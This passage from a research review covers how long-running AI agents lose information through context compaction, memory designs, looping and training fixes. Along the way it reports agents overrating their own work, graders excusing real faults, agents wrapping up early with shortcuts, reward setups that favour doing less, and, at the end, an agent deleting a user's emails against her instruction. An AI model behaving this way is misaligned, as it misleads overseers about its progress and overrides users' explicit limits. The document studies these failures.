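To find out which compactions caused the trouble, Min and colleagues restarted runs at 197 compaction points. From each point, they ran the agent to the end nine times with the new summary and nine times with the text that the summary had replaced, without further compaction. The summary lengthened the rest of the run at 151 of the 197 points, but by more than five steps at only 12. At 11 points, it cut the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points.

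They also proved that these local measurements account for the whole loss. Let $H_k$ be the drop in expected success caused by the $k$-th compaction when no others follow. Then

$$J_{\text{full}} - J_{\text{compacted}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k H_k\right]$$

where each $J$ is an overall success rate. After one compaction, a run proceeds exactly as an uncompacted run would until the next compaction, so the intermediate terms cancel when the drops are added. An early summary's mistake counts against that summary even if it does its damage much later.

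In the 15 failed runs, 43 of the 67 compactions produced summaries that left the chance of success unchanged, while 27 of the 130 compactions in successful runs lowered it. Someone who looks only at how a run ended could easily blame the wrong summary.

### Deleted, distorted or unused

One of the harmful summaries came from a task in which the agent had to work out how much money the user had received from coworkers since a certain date. The agent had found 36 payments totalling 1,676, but hadn't yet checked which senders were coworkers. The summary left out the restriction to coworkers and recorded 1,676 as the answer to use. In all three continuations without the summary, the agent checked the user's contacts and gave the correct answer, 786. It did so in only one of the three with the summary. The total was accurate, and the agent used it, but the summary had presented an unfinished calculation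 as a decision.

Another summary omitted the exact calls that an agent needed to log in to two apps. The task was to split an internet bill among roommates, and the agent had already read the login documentation for both apps. The summary recorded that it had done so but described the calls only in general terms. The agent then reopened the documentation and logged in to the apps separately. It still succeeded every time, but took 14 steps on average instead of 9. In a transcript, the effect of the missing calls would look like the agent ignoring a record of finished work.

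In both AppWorld cases, the agent lacked information it needed. Better summaries should prevent such errors, but they can't stop an agent from repeating a call when the original call and its result are already in the input. The clearest evidence of that fault is still the quarter of Qwen3-8B's compacted runs that repeated a fully visible call.

### Small budgets and real ones

Researchers set the budgets in most of these experiments far below the limits of current models. Chen and colleagues summarised Gemini's history at 1,400 tokens so that compaction would happen at all. The September study used budgets of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens to produce two or three compactions per task. When GPT-5.6 Luna kept its full history, its longest input on each AppWorld task averaged about 12,500 tokens, which fits easily in any current window. A summary that shares 4,096 tokens with recent messages has little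 room for detail, so each compaction may well lose less in ordinary use.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* tested more realistic sizes. For two models with million-token windows, moving the compaction threshold between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens made no meaningful difference to performance. Saving the full text to a file before each compaction also didn't consistently help. Either the summaries kept what these tasks needed, or the agents made little use of the file.

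The harm done by compaction depends on the kind of task as well as the size of the window. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) took successful runs, compacted their histories at different points, and tested whether the agent could still finish. The later the compaction, the more it hurt performance on search tasks and the less it hurt performance on coding tasks. This is probably because a coding agent's finished work is saved in its files, while the evidence a search agent has gathered may exist only in its history.

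Good benchmark scores can also hide a loss that matters to the user. The study that found performance insensitive to the threshold is also the one in which agents lost about two of their three rules by the tenth compaction. A benchmark that scores only the finished work won't detect a missing rule unless breaking it changes the result.

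## Do notes, task lists and external memory keep an agent on track?

External memory should make up for some of what summaries lose, because the agent can go back to what it stored. But a stored copy isn't enough by itself: in one of the compaction experiments, saving the full history to a file made no consistent difference. The main designs differ in what they store, who writes it and when, and how it gets back into the model's input.

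| Design | What it stores | Who writes it, and when | How it comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paging | Old parts of the history | The model moves them out as the window fills | The model asks for them |
| Progress files and feature lists | Finished work and open requirements | The agent, at the end of each session | The next session starts by reading them |
| Context reset | The current state and the next steps | The old agent, just before the reset | The new agent gets them as its starting input |
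| Folding | The result of a finished subtask | The agent, when the subtask ends | The result stays in view, and some versions can reopen the steps behind it |
| Separate manager | Requirements, files and facts that an auditor has checked | The manager, after each round of work | The harness gives them to a new agent every round |

### Moving old text out of the window

MemGPT, which Packer and colleagues introduced in 2023, borrowed the idea of paging from operating systems. When a computer runs short of fast memory, it moves some data to disk and brings it back when a program needs it. *State & Memory Management*, an online guide to agent design, describes MemGPT as a form of paging in which the model itself controls the swapping.

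In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) let models replace any stretch of their history with a summary and later fetch the original text by its label. In the comparison runs, the harness summarised the history whenever the context window was 80% full. The models had to answer 90 questions about US federal finances from a large collection of documents. With a budget of 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 21% when the harness decided what to summarise and 56% when the model decided.

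The gain shrank as the budget grew, and on a set of machine learning competitions it was small even at the smallest budgets. Claude Opus 5.5 edited its history in only 4% of tasks and did worse than the baseline at small budgets. GPT fetched archived text after at least 19% of its compactions, Kimi K3 after 7% and DeepSeek V4 Pro after 3%. The models apparently left most archived text unread. Much of GPT's gain therefore probably came from choosing well what to summarise and when.

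### Showing the agent its own context

A model receives its context as plain text, usually with no indication of how long each part is. Xu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, asked four models to estimate the size of their own contexts. The median error ranged from 43% to 84%.

The VISTA system adds a dashboard to the model's input. The dashboard shows the size and age of each block of the context, whether the agent has archived it, and how much room remains. The agent can save a block word for word to a file, replace it with a short summary, and read the file again later. If the context exceeds the limit, the harness switches off the ordinary tools until the agent has made room. In terms of situation awareness, the sizes help an agent perceive the state of its context, and the remaining room helps it foresee running out.

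The percentages below are tasks solved. LOCA-bench has the longest runs, BrowseComp-Plus is a research benchmark, and GAIA has shorter general tasks.

| Version | LOCA-bench | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 22.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% |
| Folding, without recovery | 34.7% | 43.3% | 64.8% |
| Archiving by a fixed rule, with recovery | 44.0% | 45.3% | 63.6% |
| VISTA without the dashboard | 37.3% | 50.0% | 68.5% |
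| VISTA without recovery | 45.3% | 43.3% | 72.1% |
| VISTA | 50.7% | 58.0% | 73.3% |

Removing the dashboard lowered the score on all three benchmarks. On LOCA-bench, the agent then did worse than a fixed archiving rule, so letting a model manage its context without information about that context can hurt performance. It also archived text 255 times and retrieved it 57 times. With the dashboard, it archived text 69 times and retrieved it 105 times.

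The gains from the dashboard and the archive look closer to additive on LOCA-bench, although Xu and colleagues describe the two as a coupled mechanism. The ordinary agent solved 17 of 75 tasks. It solved 27 with only the dashboard, 28 with only archiving, and 38 with both.

They also prove that an agent sometimes can't do without recovery. Suppose the history contains $N$ blocks of $k$ random bits, the agent can keep only $B$ bits, and a later step needs an exact copy of one block chosen at random. Without a way to get old text back,

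$$P(\text{success}) \le \frac{B}{Nk} + \frac{1}{k}$$

If an agent needs one of 100 random 1,000-bit blocks but has room for only 20,000 bits, it can succeed at most about 20% of the time. With a complete archive it can always succeed, as long as the labels and the block it needs fit in the window. Real histories aren't random, and an agent can often repeat a lookup, so an archive helps less in practice. Removing recovery lowered VISTA's score by about 15 points on BrowseComp-Plus, 5 on LOCA-bench and 1 on GAIA.

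### Folding away finished subtasks

Suppose an agent reads thirty emails to find the date of one exam. Folding keeps the date and removes the emails from the context. It happens when a subtask ends, so it is less likely to interrupt work in progress than compaction at a fixed threshold.

The folding method in the table comes from Context-Folding, a 2025 design. An agent using it solved 26 of the 75 LOCA-bench tasks, nine more than the ordinary agent. Context-Folding normally includes training the model to fold, but those runs used Gemini 3 Flash, which presumably hadn't had that training, so the result may understate what the design can do.

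*Self-GC* (Hao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) makes folding reversible. A separate model decides which blocks to fold, shorten or delete, and the harness keeps an exact copy of anything it folds. On 33 difficult sessions from a deployed agent, 85% of the edited histories still contained everything the later turns needed, compared with 55% to 70% under fixed rules such as folding the oldest turns. But Self-GC removed 44% of the text and the rules removed at least 62%, so some of its advantage comes from cutting less. A language model judged whether the necessary details remained, and nobody reran the tasks to check whether the agent could finish them.

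### Files for the next session

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes a harness for coding projects that span many sessions. In the first session, an agent sets up the project and its records. In each later session, an agent starts with an empty context window, makes some progress and adds an update to a progress file. The next agent reads that file and the version control history, which records every saved change to the code.

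The harness also has a feature list, which breaks a request such as "build a Slack clone" into requirements, each with a flag for whether its tests pass. According to the conference site AI Engineer, the team stored the list in JSON, a strict data format, because models were less likely to overwrite it.

ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) lists the faults these files were meant to correct: incomplete features, duplicated work and projects declared finished too early. All three involve the second level of situation awareness, which is understanding what the facts mean for the task. Some of the files help with this more than others, because version control records what actually changed in the code, while a progress file records what the agent believed it had done.

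Notes can also leave out too much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes notes without being prompted, and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tried using them in place of its own summaries. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that performance fell and that the model sometimes paraphrased the task and omitted important details. Cognition gives no figures for the comparison and thinks better prompts could improve the notes.

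### Wrapping up too early

Sonnet 4.5 also tended to start finishing up when it estimated that its context window was nearly full, sometimes taking shortcuts or leaving work undone. Developers call this "context anxiety", and it affected the design of harnesses. Cognition saw it even when the model had plenty of room, and found that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left.

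When Cognition enabled a million-token context window but capped its use at 200,000 tokens, the model behaved normally. The usable space was no larger than before, so the earlier problem probably came from the model's estimate of how much space it had left. Reminders in the prompt also helped, but only when Cognition put them at both the beginning and the end.

Anthropic found that compaction alone wasn't enough for Sonnet 4.5, because the agent carried on from a shortened history and could still wrap up its work too early. Context resets gave it a clean start, but they made the harness slower and more complicated, and the handover had to contain everything the next agent needed. The next model, Claude Opus 4.5, largely stopped wrapping up early, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight". Anthropic dropped them and ran each build as one continuous session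 with automatic compaction.

These observations come from developers, who gave no counts. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) counted a related behaviour. They gave six models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which $n$ disks take at least $2^n-1$ moves, and looked for attempts where the model gave up and wrote that the solution would be too long. This accounted for 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures but only 11% of Sonnet 4.5's, although Sonnet 4.5 is the model that hurried in agent harnesses as its context window filled. The two behaviours may therefore be separate problems.

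Models that expressed this worry overestimated the tokens their solutions needed by about 24%, while the others underestimated them by 19%. But each model made its estimate after the attempt, so we can't conclude from these figures that a bad estimate made it stop.

Some models still finish early. When Devoto and colleagues warned Claude Opus 5.5 that a 64,000-token budget was nearly full, it usually gave its answer, while the other models mostly freed up space and continued. Finishing was more reasonable here than in Sonnet 4.5's case because the limit was real, but Opus could have summarised its history and kept working.

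### Agents that grade their own work

Resets don't help an agent that wrongly believes it has done well. Anthropic found that agents confidently praised their own work even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst in design, where no test gives a clear pass or fail, but poor judgement also affected work with checkable results.

Anthropic responded by giving the grading to a separate agent. At first, that agent was also too lenient. It would find a real fault, explain it away as unimportant, and approve the work. Making it stricter took several rounds of reading its logs and rewriting its prompt, but Anthropic still found this much easier than making an agent critical of its own work.

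The full harness had a planner, a builder and an evaluator. Before each stage of work, the builder and evaluator agreed on what would count as done, with 27 criteria for one stage. The evaluator then used the running program as a customer would. Anthropic asked both this harness and a single agent for a program for making retro video games. The single agent's game ignored the player's controls. The harness produced a game that worked, with some rough edges, at more than 20 times the cost. The comparison used one run of each, and the harness added a planner and staged work as well as an evaluator, so it doesn't establish how much the evaluator contributed.

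Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that adding a separate grader that works from written criteria raised task success by up to 10 points in the company's tests. Some of the gain may come from clearer criteria and from the extra attempt the agent gets after each criticism.

### A manager that records only checked progress

LongHorizon-Harness applies the same separation to the agent's memory. A manager keeps the task state and assigns one subtask at a time. An executor with an empty history carries it out and reports back. An auditor then checks the result without seeing the executor's reasoning. The auditor can inspect the computer but isn't allowed to change anything. The manager marks a requirement as complete only if the auditor's evidence supports it. The manager has no access to the computer, so it can't act on anything outside the record.

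Ma and colleagues compared this with ordinary harnesses, using Qwen 3.7-Plus for every role:

| Benchmark | Ordinary harness | LongHorizon-Harness | Tokens compared with the ordinary harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench (desktop and command-line work) | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times |
| OSWorld 2.0 (desktop work) | 2.8% | 8.3% | 3.6 times (output only) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 69.7% | 77.2% | 0.76 times |

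The Terminal-Bench result is the easiest to interpret. The gain is modest, but the agents used fewer tokens, so extra computation can't explain it. On WeaveBench, extra computation might explain part of the gain. The OSWorld result is harder to interpret because LongHorizon-Harness could also run commands, while the ordinary agent could only use the screen.

In a test with Claude Opus 4.7 on 34 OSWorld tasks, the new harness raised the number completed from 7 to 12. It completed eight tasks that the baseline hadn't, but failed three that the baseline had completed. With so few tasks, this difference could easily be due to chance.

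Ma and colleagues didn't remove the manager, the auditor or the fresh starts one at a time, so their results support the whole arrangement but don't show which part produced them.

### One wrong "done"

In the earlier invented example, an agent has to convert twelve configuration files, and file 5 fails its test. Suppose the agent keeps its own task list and marks file 5 as done because it has written the new version. After a context reset, a new agent reads the list, starts on file 9 and has no reason to test file 5 again. When it finishes, it reports that all twelve files are ready. Checking this report against the list would not reveal the failure, because the list also shows file 5 as done.

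With an audited list, the executor makes the same mistake and reports that file 5 is done. The auditor runs the test and sees it fail. The manager keeps file 5 open and makes the repair the next subtask, so the mistake adds one round.

This works only if the auditor checks the right thing. If the manager had asked for "file 5 in the new format", the auditor would have approved the broken file, and the false entry would have had evidence attached to it. Ma and colleagues describe a similar problem in a task that required an agent to apply heading styles in a document through the program's own menus. The ordinary agent edited the underlying file directly, saw headings that looked right, and scored zero. With LongHorizon-Harness, the auditor confirmed the style of all 15 headings in the file.

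A rough calculation shows how much an imperfect auditor can help. Let $q$ be the chance that the agent wrongly marks a subtask as done, $m$ the share of those mistakes that the auditor misses, and $n$ the number of subtasks. If the mistakes are independent,

$$P(\text{no false entries}) = (1 - qm)^n$$

If each of twenty subtasks has a 5% chance of a false entry ($q = 0.05$), an unaudited list has a 36% chance of containing none. An auditor that misses one mistake in five raises this to 82%. The gain may be smaller when the same model does the work and audits it, because it may misread a requirement the same way both times. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a misread requirement can lead to a "confidently verified wrong answer". On Terminal-Bench's data science tasks, success fell from 79% to 67%, although that is a difference of only three runs.

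*CompAct-Bench* includes a case in which a false entry did harm. An agent was looking for a school and had found one that matched two clues but contradicted two others. The original agent kept searching. Twelve models each wrote a summary of the work at that point, and other agents continued from those summaries. With ten of the summaries, the agents mostly gave a wrong answer early. The earliest wrong answers came after only two actions, from agents whose summaries either had the heading "Answer Identified" or explained the contradictions away.

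### Giving up on a failed method

An agent can have a record in memory that a method failed and still not try another. In one WeaveBench task, the ordinary agent recognised that a dialog box in Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, had stopped responding, but it kept going back to the box for more than 400 steps. This resembles the set-shifting failures in Ye's experiment, where an agent noted that its tools had failed and kept using them.

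LongHorizon-Harness recorded the failed dialog and the evidence that was still missing. Later executors looked for that evidence, and the score rose from 0.59 to 0.92. The record may have helped, but so may the manager's choice of the next subtask. Starting fresh may also have helped, because a new executor's context has no pattern of hundreds of clicks on the same box to continue.

The other memory designs offer less help here. Paging and folding keep information available, but neither includes a rule for when the agent should change its approach. Listing failed methods may not help much either, since action ledgers had little effect on loops in the compaction experiments. Notes can even keep a bad method in use, as happened with the saved phone script that stopped after 130 contacts.

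Anthropic required one website-building agent to refine its design after each evaluation if the scores were improving, and otherwise to try something entirely different. In one run, the agent replaced a museum page on the tenth round with a 3D gallery that visitors walk through. Unlike a plain note, the rule connects feedback to a decision. But the page it replaced was already polished, so this example doesn't show that the rule can make an agent abandon a method that isn't working.

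### Errors that memory adds

A note that was correct when one agent wrote it can be wrong by the time another agent reads it. Ma and colleagues found this in tasks where a user supplied new information partway through. If that information didn't replace the old evidence, the auditor could confirm an outdated state. Checking more often wouldn't help if every check used the old requirement.

Retrieval can fail too. The VISTA agent without a dashboard seldom reopened what it had archived, and an agent can't look for a fact if it doesn't know it's missing. Cognition described this problem with Sonnet 4.5's notes. It also saw the agent sometimes use more tokens writing summaries than solving the task.

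Managing context can itself distract an agent. Devoto and colleagues normally told models to consider compacting their context only when the window was 85% full. Without that instruction, Kimi K3 first compacted at a median of 29% of a 128,000-token budget. With budgets of 128,000 tokens or more, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 points lower when they managed their own histories than when the harness did.

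Memory stores that last across many sessions need maintenance. Anthropic offers a scheduled process called "dreaming", which reviews past sessions, looks for recurring mistakes and reorganises the stored memories. Developers can let it change the memories automatically or approve each change first. Approval matters more for a shared store than for one agent's notes, because a false lesson can mislead every agent that reads the store.

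### What newer models no longer need

Anthropic simplified its harness by first removing the resets that Sonnet 4.5 had needed. With Opus 4.6, it tried removing the remaining parts one at a time. The builder no longer had to work in short stages and stayed on task for more than two hours while building a music production program. Anthropic kept the planner because the agent built programs with fewer features without it.

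Anthropic moved the evaluator to the end of the run, where it still found that the music program couldn't record sound and that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. Anthropic concluded that a separate evaluator is worth its cost only when a task is near the limit of what the model can do alone. It published no success rates for these removals, so they show only what one developer found it could do without on a few projects.

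Some forms of outside help are still useful to better models. VISTA improved results for all four models that Xu and colleagues tested, including the stronger ones. But tests by Devoto and colleagues suggest that current models with ample context windows gain little from managing their own history.

Anthropic's hosted service for long-running agents now keeps a full log of each session outside the context window, and an agent can go back to the events just before a particular action. The harness separately selects which events the model sees, and developers can replace how it selects them as models change without losing the log.

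## Can repetition be blocked or trained away?

A better record doesn't prevent every repeat. Developers can also have the harness limit, detect or refuse repeated calls, or train the model to make fewer of them.

### Limits and detectors

The simplest safeguard is a limit on the number of turns, which popular frameworks for building agents let developers set. The limit only helps if it covers the part of the program that repeats. A virtual assistant published by NVIDIA responds to an empty reply from its model by adding "Respond with a real output." to the conversation and trying again. Nothing limits the number of attempts, and each one makes the conversation longer.

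*When Agents Do Not Stop* introduces IAL-Scan, a tool that looks for such gaps before the program runs. It maps the paths by which a model's output can trigger further model or tool calls, then checks whether a firm limit covers each path. Across 6,549 agent projects, it flagged 74 cases, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. The tool can't detect an agent that wastes 90 of its 100 permitted turns, because the program does have a limit and the fault lies in the model's choices.

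Some tools detect repetition while an agent is running. OpenHands flags a run after four identical results, three errors from the same action, three messages in a row without progress, or six rounds of alternating between two steps, and can then halt it. OpenRouter lets developers use a stronger model for the next turn and then switch back.

In their DeLoop experiments, Chen and colleagues tried three responses to a stuck Qwen3-8B agent: ending the run, reminding the agent that it was stuck, and having it critique its own work. None improved the success rate, which was between 21.7% and 24.3%, compared with 25.1% without any response, a difference that could be chance. The share of runs with loops hardly changed either, but that is weak evidence because a run counts as looping from its first repeat, before the detector fires. Run length is stronger evidence, and runs with the reminder were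 almost as long as runs without it, at 14.85 steps against 15.00.

Reminders changed the behaviour of coding agents in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026). The study's software, ToolPulse, monitored three models on 90 bug-fixing tasks. When it correctly flagged an unproductive stretch of work, the agent made a substantive change between 61.6% and 90.9% of the time, and short reminders worked best overall. But the agents fixed about as many bugs as they did without help, which suggests that an agent can abandon a bad approach without having a better one.

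### Falling variety as a warning

A harness might do better to act before the loop starts. In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues measured how uncertain the model in a command-line agent was about each action, again using entropy. In runs that ended in a loop, entropy drifted away from its normal level tens to hundreds of turns before the repetition began. A statistical test that compares recent actions with those from loop-free runs can detect this drift while the agent is working.

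They then tried raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses among likely continuations, and separately tried summarising the history.

| Model | Loop rate without intervention | With higher temperature | With a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Summarising reduced loops slightly less but better preserved the accuracy of strong models. This seems to conflict with the finding that compaction makes agents loop more. The difference may be that these summaries replaced histories that were already becoming repetitive, while ordinary compaction also replaces useful ones.

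Higher temperature probably doesn't address the cause. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, studied models that repeat text in their reasoning. They argue that a model may loop because the useful step is hard to learn and an unhelpful one is easy. Suppose its training examples take the useful step 70% of the time and return to the start 30% of the time, but the model can't tell the useful step from four others. It will then give each of the five a probability of

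$$\frac{1-0.3}{5} = 0.14$$

and returning to the start a probability of 0.3. If it always picks the likeliest option, it returns to the start every time. Randomness lets it escape, but it still has only a 14% chance of choosing the right step. Chen and colleagues' results show how loosely loops and success are connected here. Raising Qwen3-8B's temperature from zero to 0.7 raised its loop rate from 57.3% to 63.3% and its success rate from 25.1% to 29.3%.

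The warning sign also depends on what researchers measure. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) measures the entropy of the mix of tools an agent has recently used, and treats a sudden rise as a sign that the agent is breaking down. This can detect disorganised switching between tools, but the entropy is zero when an agent calls only one tool, however many times it repeats the call.

### Refusing the duplicate call

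A harness can block a call that the agent has already made. Chen and colleagues' blocker returned the earlier result with a warning, and the share of Qwen3-8B's runs that executed a loop fell from 57.3% to 5.7%. But the agent still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the blocker (69.8%). Runs were barely shorter and used slightly more text, and the success rate stayed at about 25%.

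In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) prevented a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, from writing a call that had already failed. Across 24 tasks, this cut repeats from 31% to 8% of failed actions. The model wrote different calls instead of rewording the old ones, but the share of tasks it solved stayed at 42%.

Gumaan's other results help explain why repeats are hard to prevent through prompting. Across six small models, recording a failed call in the history made the model more likely to write it again, and most of the effect came from the wording of the call itself. An instruction not to repeat failed calls didn't reliably reduce repetition. (The prompt that helped GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro switch tools also told them what to do instead, and those models are far larger.) Deleting the failed attempt was worse, raising repeats to 80%. The deletion restored the earlier input, which tended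 to produce the same call because the model always chose its most likely output.

Having an agent plan its whole sequence of calls before it starts may reduce repetition without any blocking. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on two question-answering benchmarks. When the model chose one call at a time, it repeated a call in 30% to 45% of tasks. When it planned the whole sequence first, it repeated a call in 1.9% of tasks on one benchmark and 5.9% on the other. Accuracy was similar in most settings. Planning first is only an option when the agent can work out most of its calls in advance.

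### Training an agent on its own loops

Since Qwen3-8B kept proposing repeats, Chen and colleagues trained the model itself. Their method, DeLoop, builds training examples from the agent's own runs:

1. Run the agent on practice tasks and find each call that repeats an earlier call and its result.
2. Use the repeated call as the bad example.
3. Look further along the same run for the first action that is a different call and not itself a loop, and use that as the good example.
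4. Attach both to the history as it stood just before the repeat.

In the server-counting run, the bad example is the repeated search and the good one is the agent's later decision to mark the server as visited. If the agent never escapes the loop, there is no good example and so no training pair. The method doesn't require knowing whether the task succeeded, and 82.6% of Qwen3-8B's 8,000 pairs came from failed runs.

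The training uses direct preference optimisation, or DPO. With $x$ as the history, $y^+$ as the good action and $y^-$ as the bad one, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from the original. The loss falls as the good action becomes more likely relative to the bad one. These are the results on CodeGym with compaction at 4,096 tokens:

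| Model | Runs with loops, before and after | Tasks solved, before and after | Steps per task, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3%, then 6.1% | 25.1%, then 25.9% | 15.0, then 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7%, then 2.0% | 17.8%, then 19.4% | 17.5, then 5.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7%, then 26.0% | 49.7%, then 55.3% | 19.2, then 15.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9%, then 12.3% | 45.1%, then 52.3% | 15.3, then 8.2 |
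| Qwen3-32B | 38.5%, then 12.9% | 37.7%, then 44.8% | 13.5, then 8.8 |

Shorter runs have fewer chances to loop, but that doesn't explain the whole drop. Even when only steps 10 to 15 of each run are counted, the share of Qwen3-8B's steps that were loops fell from 32.8% to 7.0%.

### Was looping the cause of failure?

For Qwen3-8B, looping seems to have been mostly a symptom of failure rather than its cause. The blocker stopped nearly all repeated calls from running without improving success. The refused calls still used up turns, but DeLoop freed those turns too, and success hardly changed. On the 164 tasks where the trained agent answered within four steps on average, it solved 30.1% in 2.7 steps. The original agent solved the same share in 13.0 steps, so its ten extra steps had no measurable benefit. This fits Pipis and colleagues' account, in which a model repeats an easy step because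 it doesn't know which step would help.

Qwen3-32B also solved more tasks, perhaps partly because a more capable model could make good use of the turns it no longer spent looping. But other results suggest that a lower loop rate isn't enough to raise success. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on pairs from Qwen3-8B, its loop rate fell to 9.3%, lower than with its own pairs, but its success rate was 44.3%, no better than before training. When they trained Qwen3-8B only on pairs from other environments, the reverse happened. It still looped in 55.3% of runs but solved 31.3% of tasks.

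The good examples may therefore teach something useful besides avoiding repeats. Several of these figures come from single runs of 300 tasks, so differences of a few points are uncertain. The two sets of pairs for Qwen3-14B differed in number as well as origin.

### Penalties, and training that causes repetition

A more direct approach is to penalise each loop during reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training favours those that score well. Chen and colleagues did this with GRPO, a method that compares attempts at the same task. Qwen3-8B's loop rate fell to 15.0% and its success rate was 24.7%. When the model instead received one looping score at the end of each run, 47.3% of runs still looped, presumably because that score didn't show which step was at fault.

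Reinforcement learning can also make a model repetitive. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on games, puzzles and a simulated shop. In one game, which involved choosing between uncertain payoffs, the models' reasoning was varied at first but later became much the same every time. The researchers call this the Echo Trap. The model repeats its reasoning across many attempts, rather than looping within one run.

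The formula for GRPO suggests why this is hard to reverse. If attempt $i$ earns reward $R_i$, its weight in training is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

When all the attempts are nearly alike and earn the same reward, the numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from them. In some runs, the spread of rewards collapsed well before performance did. Training only on the tasks with the most varied rewards delayed the collapse, and in one environment prevented it.

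A later study found that reasoning can look varied and still be empty. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe models that vary their wording but write much the same thing whatever the problem is. They separate the two with an identity from information theory:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

The total variety of the reasoning, $H(Z)$, is the sum of the part that depends on the problem, $I(X;Z)$, and the variety in reasoning about the same problem, $H(Z \mid X)$. Entropy monitors track $H(Z \mid X)$, which can stay high while the dependence on the problem disappears. Falling entropy isn't always bad, since a model should become more certain as it learns. *Long-MDR* (2026) therefore treats a sustained fall as a failure only if rewards have also stopped rising, and in that case returns to an earlier saved version of the model.

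Extra rewards can cause a more complete collapse. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, rewarded agents for predicting what they would observe next. In household tasks, their predictions became almost perfect while their success rate fell to nearly zero. (Repeating an action that changes nothing is one easy way to make the next observation predictable.)

Making the bonus smaller didn't help, and the formula shows why. If every attempt in a group fails, the rewards differ mainly in the bonus $\lambda s_i$, so

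$$A_i \approx \frac{\lambda(s_i - \bar{s})}{\lambda\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}$$

and the size of the bonus, $\lambda$, cancels out. Wang tried values from 0.01 to 0.1, and all ended with at most 1% success. Removing the division by the standard deviation brought performance back to the level without the bonus. A small penalty for repeated calls, added to the reward in the same way, could be amplified too. In a group where every attempt fails, the highest weight might go to an agent that simply did less.

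### The cost of suppressing too much

An agent that makes only one call can't loop. With a higher learning rate, DeLoop cut Qwen3-8B's loop rate to 0.7%, but the agent took only 1.6 steps per task and its success rate fell to 19.3%. Loop rate alone would make this the best version. The standard version also tends to finish early. At 250 points where the original agent had looped, Chen and colleagues let each version choose its next action. These are three of the possible choices:

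| Version of Qwen3-8B | Repeated the call | Took the recorded escape | Ended the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.6% | 20.8% | 3.6% |
| DeLoop | 6.0% | 19.2% | 24.0% |
| Direct penalty | 5.6% | 18.8% | 26.0% |

Neither form of training made the agent more likely to take the escape it had once found. The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on the gap in likelihood between the good and bad actions. Training can widen that gap by making the bad action much less likely, even if the good one also becomes slightly less likely, and the training logs show that this happened.

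DeLoop cut loops from 24.9% of Qwen3-8B's steps to 2.5%, but it also cut useful repeats, those that returned something new, from 10.6% to 5.8%. Because runs also became much shorter, useful repeats fell from about 1.6 per task to 0.3. When an earlier repeat had returned a different result, making another try reasonable, the original agent tried again 51.7% of the time and the trained agent 36.1%. Making fewer useful repeats didn't measurably lower success in CodeGym, but it could matter more for an agent that has to rerun tests after every edit or wait for a server to recover. Blocking repeats could harm an agent that reruns tests more than training would, because the blocker would return the test result from before the edit.

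Penalties on tool use in general carry a similar risk. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training can teach a model to avoid tools altogether. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, saw this in a 27-billion-parameter model, which drifted towards making no calls under a conventional reward for efficiency. Their alternative charges for missing evidence as well as for calls:

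$$u = \frac{\text{calls} + \text{repeated calls}}{\text{budget}} + (1 - \text{share of evidence found})$$

The budget is an estimate, fixed before training, of how many calls the task needs. Repeated calls count twice. If the budget is four, an agent that makes five calls, including one repeat, and finds half the evidence has a cost of $6/4 + 1/2 = 2$. An agent that makes no calls and finds nothing still has a cost of 1. Under this reward, a failed attempt always scores below a successful one, however few calls it makes.

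Ye and colleagues trained models of three sizes, each with a low-effort and a high-effort setting. None stopped using tools. On the GAIA benchmark, five of the six combinations solved more tasks with fewer tool calls than the original models. On four other question sets, the 9-billion-parameter model made fewer calls but also answered fewer questions correctly at both settings.

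## What do these failures mean for the people who oversee agents?

Blocking and training can cut wasted calls, but they don't protect a user whose agent loses an instruction and then does something the user had forbidden. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described such a case. She had asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. It started deleting messages anyway.

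### Deleted email and ignored stop messages

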